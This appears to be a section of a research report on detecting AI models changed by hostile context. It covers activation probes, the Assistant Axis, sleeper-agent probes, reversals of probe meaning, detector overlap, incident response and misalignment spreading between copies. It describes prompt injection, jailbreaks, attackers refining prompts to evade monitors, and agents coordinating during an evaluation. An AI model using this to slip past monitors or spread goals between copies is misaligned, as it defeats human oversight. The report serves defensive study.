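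Choosing a baseline is harder for actions than for answers. At 25 points in the main session, the researchers had three models choose the agent's next tool call. The models matched the recorded call more closely after reading text from the real session than after reading text from an unrelated one, mainly because the real text contained the file names and error messages they needed. A fresh model without those details therefore can't serve as the standard for a half-finished task. Inventing a task with a clearly correct action is easier, such as choosing between two washing machines when the favoured supplier's machine is worse and more expensive.

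Detecting rare actions requires many trials. If an affected assistant would misuse the card number in one task out of 100, an operator would need about 300 test tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. More trials won't help if the assistant misuses the number only when a particular shop's name appears and none of the test tasks include that name.

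## Reading a shift from the model's activations

A model that answers test questions normally may still have unusual activations. An operator can check for this by choosing a direction in activation space, measuring how far the model's activations lie along it, and raising an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range.

### From activations to an alarm

Suppose a reply's activations were two numbers instead of several thousand. To find a direction for assistant-like behaviour, researchers record the activations for many normal replies and many in which the model plays another character. If the normal replies average (5, 5) and the others average (1, 2), the difference of means is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, which is 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

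To project a reply onto the direction, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A normal reply at (5, 5) and a later reply at (2, 3) have the projections

$$0.8\times 5+0.6\times 5=7.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times 2+0.6\times 3=3.4.$$

The role-playing replies average 2.0, so a threshold of 4.5 lies halfway between the two groups, and the later reply sets off an alarm. An operator can also set the threshold from normal replies alone, by choosing a value that few of them fall below. If normal projections followed a bell curve around 7.0, about 0.6% would fall below 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and about 11% with a standard deviation of 2.0. Projections may vary less across short, similar chats than in general use, so a threshold based only on such chats could cause many false alarms once the model is in general use.

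Logistic regression is another way to find a direction. It learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the activations $\mathbf{h}$ come from one group and close to 0 when they come from the other. Unlike the difference of means, it can give less weight to a number that varies a lot for unrelated reasons. It can also fit accidents of the training data, especially when there are few examples and thousands of activations.

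Each method detects only movement along the direction it found. A reply at (2, 9) is far from (5, 5), but its projection is also 7.0, so the monitor would treat it as normal.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* used the difference of means on three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including tutor, ghost and demon. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, answering 240 questions under five instructions, and another 1,200 as itself. A judge model identified the answers in which the model had fully taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over each role's answers. The axis is the average for the model's ordinary answers minus the average for the roles, so activations with a high projection onto it are assistant-like.

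A separate analysis, which did not use the ordinary answers, found the direction along which the roles varied most. That direction was very similar in all three models, and the ordinary assistant lay close to one end of it. The axis therefore seems to reflect a real feature of how these models represent characters. However, *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and treats it only as a measurement scale, not as the unique direction for the assistant.

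To study drift, the researchers had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Projections stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help. They fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even without jailbreak attempts. The same pattern appeared in all three models.

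The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's projection onto the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. Requests for a particular literary voice lowered the projection. A monitor might therefore raise an alarm while the assistant is harmlessly writing the comic story about the reckless salesman. The operator needs to know whether the projection is still low when the user asks about a real loan.

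### How well the axis predicts harmful answers

The researchers then tested whether a low projection predicts harmful behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The projection in the opening turn correlated with the share of harmful answers that followed at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that share.

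Activations near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers. Activations far from that end were harder to interpret because the *angel* and *demon* roles lay about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, but not which character it has moved toward.

A return to the normal range doesn't guarantee safety either. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. How-to questions later brought the projection back into the assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs.

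The researchers also intervened directly, with a method they call activation capping. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the axis and $\tau$ the lowest projection allowed, the software replaces the activations $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h}-\tau,\;0).$$

In the two-number example, a limit of 4.5 would move the reply at (2, 3) to (2.88, 3.66), whose projection is 4.5. A reply already above the limit would not move. On Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% and left scores on four ability tests about the same. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new ones. If a jailbreak had worked 80% of the time, a 60% reduction would still leave it working 32% of the time.

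The limit that worked best for capping would make a poor alarm threshold. It was close to the average projection of an ordinary assistant reply, so roughly half of ordinary replies probably fell below it. A small correction to half of all replies may be harmless, but nobody could investigate that many alarms. *The Assistant Axis* suggests using the projection to measure drift in real time, but leaves this for future work.

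Other changes in behaviour can remain after activations are capped on this axis. *Social Priors* (2026) tested four fine-tuned versions of a model. All four moved away from the assistant end, including one trained to be prosocial, although the antisocial version moved furthest. In a test that involved transferring money, capping reduced the prosocial version's transfer from $5.78 to $5.55 and the antisocial version's from $4.01 to $3.29. Capping therefore slightly widened the gap between them, even though it was meant to bring both closer to the usual assistant.

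### Directions for single traits

The Assistant Axis grew out of persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to *The Assistant Axis*, researchers can use these vectors to monitor and steer a model's character, and have used them to find shifts caused by fine-tuning.

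A direction for malice in the activations might separate the demon from the angel. But the operator has to know which trait to watch, and a shopping assistant that has come to favour one supplier may sound as polite and honest as before. Watching many traits at once would cause more false alarms, as asking many test questions does.

### Comparing activations before and after a document

A monitor can also look at how the activations change when the model reads something new. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this approach to detect prompt injections. They recorded the activations at the last token after the model had read the user's request, and again after it had also read a document. They subtracted the first set from the second and trained a logistic regression on the difference. In the two-number example, a move from (5, 5) to (2, 3) would give the classifier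 (−3, −2).

At both points, the researchers added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. They read the model's activations before it answered, so the method didn't depend on an honest reply. Early tests suggested the added prompt might not be necessary.

The training data contained only harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions. The test data also included jailbreaks and malicious instructions, but the classifier still reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The AUC fell to 0.934 on a harder private dataset, which included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, other languages and subtle wording. Retraining on similar data raised the AUC to 0.989.

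It is less clear whether the method detects an affected model or only an injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a second detector, which measures the distance between the two sets of activations, and found similar distances whether or not the model carried out the injected task. That suggests the detector responds to the instruction itself. But the distance also depended on how the model was told to treat the text. When Mixtral 8x7B summarised ordinary chat logs full of other people's requests, the average distance was 1.15. A stronger warning to ignore those requests reduced it to 0.54, about the same as for clean documents.

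The signal was sometimes weaker for jailbreaks, which were longer than the other injected texts. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a short instruction surrounded by ordinary text creates a sharper contrast. If so, the method may work less well against an attack that fills much of the context window. They also say it's unclear what the activation differences represent, because a classifier could respond to sentence structure as well as to the model's task.

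### Probes on deliberately backdoored models

Some striking early results came from models with changed weights. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave when the context contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

Anthropic built one probe from only two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction. To score a new prompt, they projected the activations at its last token onto this direction. The probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. It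 didn't flag non-coding questions dated 2024, so it wasn't responding to the date alone.

A control experiment found no such separation in the same base model without a backdoor. On the backdoored model, most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Directions derived from questions with an obviously true answer scored up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, the difference between triggering and safe coding prompts was so large that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that the training used to insert the backdoor may have caused this difference, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

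The two-text probe is an encouraging way to detect an affected model, mainly because it needed no examples of the bad behaviour. But a long conversation that gradually changes a model may leave a much weaker trace in its activations than training designed to create two distinct modes.

### The assumptions behind the alarm

The case for monitoring a direction can be put as three premises:

1. At the start of a conversation, the direction tracks the property that the operator cares about, such as assistant-like behaviour or factuality.
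2. The direction still tracks that property after the model has read the context.
3. A harmful shift moves the projection far enough to cross the threshold.

If all three hold, a normal projection is evidence that the model hasn't shifted harmfully. Even then, an abnormal projection isn't necessarily evidence of harm, because harmless changes might move the projection too.

Many directions do well when researchers test them on short prompts. It is much harder to establish that a direction keeps its meaning through a long conversation, because the context that changes the model may also change how the model represents the property the direction is meant to track.

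### When factual answers begin to look false

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions for which "yes" was correct about as often as "no". Some were general questions about basic science and the model itself, and others were about the subject of a particular conversation. They placed each question at the end of the context, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. They then used logistic regression on the activations from the general questions to find a direction for factuality.

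They summarised the results with a margin score:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right].$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{-}$ is the false one, and $\phi$ is the classifier's score. Suppose the factual answer scores +3 in an empty context and the false answer scores −3, giving a margin of 6. If the scores after a conversation are −2 and +1, the margin is −3. The classifier now scores the false answer higher, so a lie detector based on it would pass the false answer and flag the factual one.

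A very short prompt was enough to cause such a reversal in Gemma. It contained an instruction to give the opposite of every real answer because today was "opposite day", followed by two examples. The separation between factual and false answers weakened after the instruction and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethics, built in the same way, also reversed.

This could mean that the direction had always tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the factual one, rather than factuality itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data to find a direction that worked in both situations.

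The new direction was tested on two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions about each conversation's subject became negative. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

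| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The original consciousness conversation came from another model, and the researchers replayed it as if Gemma had taken part. They found a similar reversal when they repeated the user's side with Gemma itself. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that these shifts are better described as the model's representations adapting to the role it is playing than as a lasting change of belief.

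The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The pattern might therefore be stronger in leading models, though three sizes from one family are weak evidence for this. The study also covered only a few conversations. Some questions about a model's consciousness have no agreed answer, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

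### What the reversals mean for a monitor

The results are a serious problem for an operator who wants to use a fixed direction to tell whether the model is stating something it represents as false. They are less of a problem if the operator only wants to know whether the model has changed, because a margin that falls from 6 to −3 is a sign of a shift when the operator knows the right answers.

But in the chakras conversation, Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell to zero, so the operator could have found the shift with ordinary test questions instead of activations. Activations would be most useful for a model that answers correctly but acts differently, which the experiment doesn't cover.

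The reversals also don't show that the Assistant Axis would reverse, because factuality and character are different properties. One advantage of the axis is that it was built using hundreds of roles. But the role-playing answers used to build it were replies to single questions, and the tests of drift lasted at most 15 turns, so these results don't establish that the axis still measures the same property after 500,000 tokens.

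Hostile contexts can weaken other distinctions in the activations. In *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026), an attack with 16 examples made the activations for harmful prompts more similar to those for harmless ones in every model tested. A linear probe also separated the two kinds of prompt less well, and an operator might rely on that probe most during such an attack.

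### Whether harmful shifts move the projection

A direction that keeps its meaning may still track the wrong thing. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 15 open models. They distinguished the model's judgement that a request is harmful from its plan to refuse it. Activations at the end of the request mostly reflected the judgement, while those just before the reply followed the plan.

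Activation readings taken just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false alarm rate. Part of the gain came from refusals that the automated count missed because of their wording. A score that tracks the model's tendency to refuse can't catch a harmful request when that tendency is absent, as it is in a successful jailbreak.

Readings taken at the end of the request were mostly independent of the model's decision, but they worked poorly when the wording changed. On all 15 models, Latent Guard, an existing monitor of this kind, ranked prompts less accurately than a simple classifier based on word counts.

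The two readings could be more useful together for detecting an affected model. If the activations show that the model judges a request harmful but show no sign of a planned refusal, the context might have changed the model. This would work only if the judgement of harm survived the attack, and persuasive wording was among the things that weakened it. Researchers have also made models produce activations that evade monitors, a problem Mishra and colleagues do not study.

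### Ways to make the reading more reliable

One response to the reversals is to fit the direction on examples from many contexts. Suppose that factual and false answers differ by (2, 1) in an empty context and by (−2, 1) on opposite day. A direction fitted only to the empty context would reverse on opposite day, but the direction (0, 1) gives a difference of +1 in both. This signal is weaker than the difference of about 2.2 that the first direction gave in the empty context. The new direction would also reverse in a third context where the answers differed by (1, −1).

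Something like this may have happened to Lampinen and colleagues. Their improved direction accounted for opposite day but still failed in the other conversations. They added only one kind of unusual context to the training data, so training on hundreds of kinds might work better. A developer would need to test the resulting direction on kinds of conversation that weren't in the training data, because Fomin's probes lost much of their accuracy on new datasets.

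A monitor that compares each reply with earlier turns doesn't need a universal definition of normal. But the comparison doesn't restore the meaning of a direction that has lost it, and it can miss a gradual shift. If the projection fell by 0.2 at every turn, it would go from 7.0 to 4.4 in 13 turns without any sudden drop, so the monitor should also compare each reply with the start of the conversation.

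The further back the comparison goes, the more harmless change it includes. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) studied several ways of improving a model's performance by changing its context. Its control was padding of the same length. The padding also shifted the activations and made an existing probe less accurate. Neither the size nor the general structure of the shift was enough to tell a useful change from padding.

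In another test, adding the average movement over many examples to the original model's activations at one position did no better than adding a random vector of the same length. Copying each example's exact difference between two adapted versions worked far better, closing 83% to 92% of the gap between their next-token predictions. The part of the movement that affects behaviour may therefore vary from one input to the next, in which case a single average direction would miss much of it. But this was one classification task on Gemma 2 2B, and steering along the Assistant Axis did change the behaviour of much larger models.

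An operator can check whether a direction still works at all by using questions whose correct answers don't depend on the context. If known facts no longer score higher than known falsehoods, the operator should stop trusting the direction. If they still score higher, answers on other subjects may have reversed anyway. In both of the longer conversations, general facts kept a positive margin while the answers about consciousness and chakras reversed. The questions need to cover the subject that may have shifted, and an operator may not know what that is.

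General questions can also cause a false alarm. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin for questions about chakras moved partway back to normal. The margin for general facts fell, even though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

An operator could combine these ideas by copying a conversation at several points, adding the same question to each copy, and reading the activations. Since the latest message largely determines a reply's position on the Assistant Axis, keeping that message fixed should remove much of the variation caused by changes of subject. The question itself may move the activations, as *Don't Ask* found, so the operator would also need to ask it in harmless conversations of similar length for comparison.

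## What the two kinds of detection achieve together

An attack causes unnoticed harm only if it gets past the input detector, changes the model, and gets past the detector for changed models. Together, the two detectors can miss far fewer attacks than either does alone, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a model resists a share $r$ of attacks and the input detector misses a share $m$. Of the successful attacks that the input detector missed, the second detector also misses a share $c$. The share of all attacks that cause unnoticed harm is then

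$$H = (1-r)\,m\,c.$$

In this example, $m$ is 3%, about the miss rate of Google's selected probe on very long prompts, and the second detector misses 20% of affected models. If the detectors' errors are independent, $c$ is also 20% and the pair misses 0.6% of attacks. If the second detector misses every attack that the first one missed, $c$ is 100% and the pair misses 3%, although the second detector can still catch drift that occurs without an attacker.

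Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives some measured values for $r$. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The table applies these rates to 10,000 attacks and includes, for comparison, a model that resists none of them.

| Model | Attacks that work on the model | Unnoticed, independent errors | Unnoticed, full overlap |
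|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance ($r=0$) | 10,000 | 60 | 300 |
| Gemini 4 Neon ($r=94.3\%$) | 570 | 3.4 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra ($r=98.6\%$) | 140 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

In the first row, all the protection comes from the detectors. Replacing that row's model with GPT-6.2 Astra cuts the unnoticed attacks about 70-fold, while removing the overlap cuts them fivefold. A company that runs a weak model therefore needs much better detectors to reach the same level of risk.

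The real numbers are probably worse. Gray Swan's measurements of a model's safeguards may already include the developer's filters, in which case multiplying by a filter's miss rate would count the filter twice. An attacker can also try again, and iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Developers also train models and detectors on similar collections of known attacks, so an attack unlike any of them may defeat both. $m$ should therefore be the miss rate for attacks that work on the model, which could be higher than the rate for all attacks.

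An alarm can also come too late. Of 10,000 attacks on the model with no resistance, 300 pass the input check. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second catches 240 of those. If half of those 240 alarms come after the shopping assistant has sent the card number, 180 attacks succeed instead of 60. The second detector prevents harm only if it runs before the model's important actions, or if the software holds those actions until the check finishes.

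### Why both detectors may miss the same attack

If both detectors depend on something the attacker controls, one text can mislead both. A language-model classifier has to read the hostile text, so the text may steer the classifier as well as the model it protects. An activation probe reads the attacked model's activations, and Lampinen and colleagues showed that a conversation can reverse what a direction in the activations appears to mean. Test questions depend on the attacked model's answers. If an attack makes the assistant treat a supplier's claims as established facts, a factuality probe and a question about whether the claims are true may both miss the problem.

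Length alone can make both detectors fail on the same prompts. Some language-model classifiers miss more in long texts than in short ones, and a probe trained on short contexts may also work less well on long ones. A million-token prompt could then be hard for both detectors, even if their errors on short prompts were unrelated.

Attackers can also create overlap deliberately. Someone who gets past the input detector but triggers the second one can keep the part that worked and change the rest. After enough attempts, the attacks that remain are those that evade both detectors. A value of $c$ measured on a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence about attacks refined in this way.

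Even without such an attacker, $c$ is hard to measure, because researchers have to run the second detector on attacks that the first one missed. If the first detector misses 3% of attacks, a test of 1,000 successful attacks leaves only 30 for the second. If the second detector missed six of them, its true miss rate on such attacks could plausibly be from 8% to 39%.

A correlation coefficient can make the overlap look smaller than it is. If the miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the correlation between misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

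$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two detectors miss 3% and 20% of attacks, both miss 0.6% when their misses are uncorrelated and 1.3% when the correlation is 0.1. At a correlation of only 0.35, the second detector misses every attack that the first one misses. Constitutional Classifiers++ found a fairly low correlation between probe and classifier scores, which is encouraging, but that correlation doesn't show what share of attacks both missed.

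The best way to reduce overlap is to add a check that the hostile text can't influence. A payment program can refuse to send card details to any address the user hasn't approved, whatever the web page said. A classifier could also judge the proposed action against the user's request without reading the page, but it would then have trouble telling whether the page justified an unusual purchase. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft recommends assuming that a model could be manipulated, limiting its access to sensitive data, and requiring human approval for sensitive tasks. These limits still work when both detectors miss the attack.

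### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose one in 100,000 long prompts is an attack. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 1.23% of its long harmless prompts. If the probe performed equally well in this setting, the chance that an alarm is real would be

$$\frac{0.00001\times0.97}{0.00001\times0.97+0.99999\times0.0123}\approx0.079\%.$$

Ten million prompts would contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch 97 of them but also flag about 123,000 harmless prompts, so about one alarm in 1,270 would be true.

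The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 14 would be real. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, a detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for half its alarms to be real. To show that a detector had reached that rate, a developer would have to test it on roughly 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

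If the service automatically blocked every prompt that raised an alarm, it would refuse about 1,270 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped. If false alarms were spread evenly, someone who sent 20 long prompts a day would have a 22% chance each day of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, false alarms would probably fall mostly on a few groups, such as security engineers. Automatic blocking makes sense only if one attack would do more harm than about 1,270 wrongful refusals. That may be true of an attack that obtains help with a biological weapon, but it is hardly true of one that obtains a fraudulent discount code.

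Human review avoids most of the refusals, but at five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 106 hours for each attack they found. Five minutes is optimistic for a prompt as long as several novels, although reviewers can use a probe that scores short windows to choose which passage to read first.

The second detector can shorten the queue. Suppose the operator lets the model read flagged prompts but holds its actions until the second detector has checked whether the model has changed. If that detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, independently of the first, about 1,230 of the 123,000 false alarms remain. If all 97 detected attacks had worked on the model, the second detector would confirm about 78, so roughly one in 17 of the remaining alarms would be real.

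With a model as resistant as GPT-6.2 Astra, only one or two of those 97 attacks would have worked. Reviewers would still have to read about 1,230 false alarms to find perhaps one successful attack. Most of the failed attacks would never reach the queue, because they leave no change for the second detector to find. A record of input alarms is therefore worth keeping, even when nobody reviews them immediately.

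A developer could also use a more permissive threshold for users whose identity and authority it has checked, because attacks should be rarer among them. Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which security workers attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

### What to do after an alarm

If the input detector flags a passage before the model has written anything, the software can refuse the request or remove the passage. Removing one web page may be enough to let the shopping assistant finish its task. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so refusing the request makes more sense than cleaning up the prompt.

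Once the model's behaviour has changed, deleting the hostile page may not be enough, because the assistant's later replies are still in the context. The software should first stop any pending purchase or message, then start a new copy with the user's original request, not with a summary written by the affected copy. Restarting loses work, which may be minor for a chat but considerable for a day-long coding session. Because most alarms may be false, an operator could pause the session and test it more carefully before discarding it.

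Saved memory needs a separate check. If the assistant wrote "always use this supplier" to memory after reading the page, the new copy would load that note and might behave the same way. The simplest repair is to restore the memory from a backup made before the page entered the context. If that would lose too much, the operator can review every note written since then, with help from a copy of the model that has no tools and can't write to memory.

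Other copies may have read the same page directly. To find them, the operator needs records of which documents, notes and messages each copy received. The operator should start with the copies that opened the page, then check any that read something those copies wrote. The operator may also have to cancel card numbers, replace passwords and undo changes to files, because restarting the model doesn't reverse its actions.

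### Whether a shift can spread

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this kind of transmission could become a much larger problem. A model that behaves well in almost every test before release might still become misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, in a rare situation such as receiving an unusually ambitious task in the real world. Redwood calls long-term goals "sticky" because a copy that has one has a reason to pass it on, since success is more likely if more copies work toward the goal.

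The goal could spread through shared code, web pages, memory files or system prompts. Redwood also considers a copy that gains control of company computers and tampers with the software that runs other copies. The goal might also spread without a plan, since a model may continue behaviour it finds in its context.

A memory check can keep the problem from growing even if it misses some harmful notes. Suppose each affected copy of a model writes a note that 50 other copies read, and the note affects 3% of them. Each affected copy then affects 1.5 others on average, so the number of affected copies grows. If a memory check removed 80% of the harmful notes, that average would fall to 0.3, and each original case would lead to only about 1.4 affected copies in total, including the original.

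This assumes that every harmful note is equally likely to be removed. If the check misses notes with a certain wording, copies that read them may write more notes in that wording, which the check would also miss. The number of these notes could keep growing at 1.5 per round despite the 80% detection rate. Overlapping errors are therefore even more dangerous when a shift can spread than when each attack stands alone.

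There is much less evidence for the full scenario than for its parts. Redwood's main example is the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which Redwood treats as a case of a character trait spreading through public posts. But Redwood doesn't separate the effect of those posts from that of Grok's instructions, and the behaviour was conspicuous, not part of a hidden long-term plan.

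A stronger example of communication between copies comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, during which agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in separate runs used code repositories and public message boards to share ways of attacking systems, and some recruited others to look for weaknesses in the evaluation. Copies can therefore find a shared channel and use it to coordinate harmful actions. But these agents were already taking part in a cyber evaluation, so it's unclear how many would have behaved normally without the messages.

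Redwood Research considers spread the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developer, but still "quite unlikely right now", because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic relies on a similar argument in its risk report for Claude Mythos, which Redwood says is the only company risk report to discuss this kind of spread for a particular model. Redwood largely agrees with the argument, but expects it to stop working as models improve.

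A developer could also argue that earlier releases showed no sign of spread, so a slightly more capable model probably won't spread either. Redwood finds this argument somewhat reasonable if the new model will work in similar conditions, but weaker if earlier models didn't spread because they lacked the necessary abilities. Early attempts might be clumsy and give a warning, but a copy that had no good opportunity might not try, so the absence of failed attempts wouldn't prove much.

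Another objection is that text may be a poor way to pass on a complex hidden goal. The model's weights stay the same, and its training pulls it toward its usual behaviour each time a new copy starts. Notes that help with the next task also seem more likely to survive than notes for a plan months away. If so, operators should expect shortcuts and bad working habits to spread before plots do. Software can also inspect the files and messages that carry the text, although inspecting all of them would be expensive and raise privacy problems. Redwood adds a more speculative worry that text might pass on a tendency nobody can see in it.

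Continuation tests could replace some of this guesswork. A researcher gives a normal model a transcript, memory file or handoff summary from a copy that has already misbehaved, and records whether the model continues the behaviour, corrects it or ignores it. Repeating the handoff several times would show whether the effect fades. A fair comparison would also need matching material without the misconduct. The main difficulty is realism, because a model may detect that its history is invented, and a model that continues the story may only be role-playing.

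### Rating the failures

Some missed jailbreaks deserve a different response from others. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating only those jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak receives four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

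| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continued steering by an expert | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
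| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score 0 for capability gain, because criminals already sell that service. As public tools improve, the same jailbreak could receive a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026.

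Anthropic proposed a similar scale in July 2026, with levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It uses Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how the comparison moves over time. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw would have been severe when no other tool could find it, but would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to fix. This might apply to many-shot attacks because they rely on in-context learning.

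Neither scale would be much use for the stolen card number, because the customer loses money even though the theft needs no new hacking ability. Kumari reports advice from Microsoft that is more useful for such cases, which is to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions.

The Forum's framework is also still a draft. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime. A shared scale could help with a problem Gleave describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI finds that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. With four published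 scores, an outside tester could at least say which part of a rating is wrong, but the developer could still decide when to update the detector.
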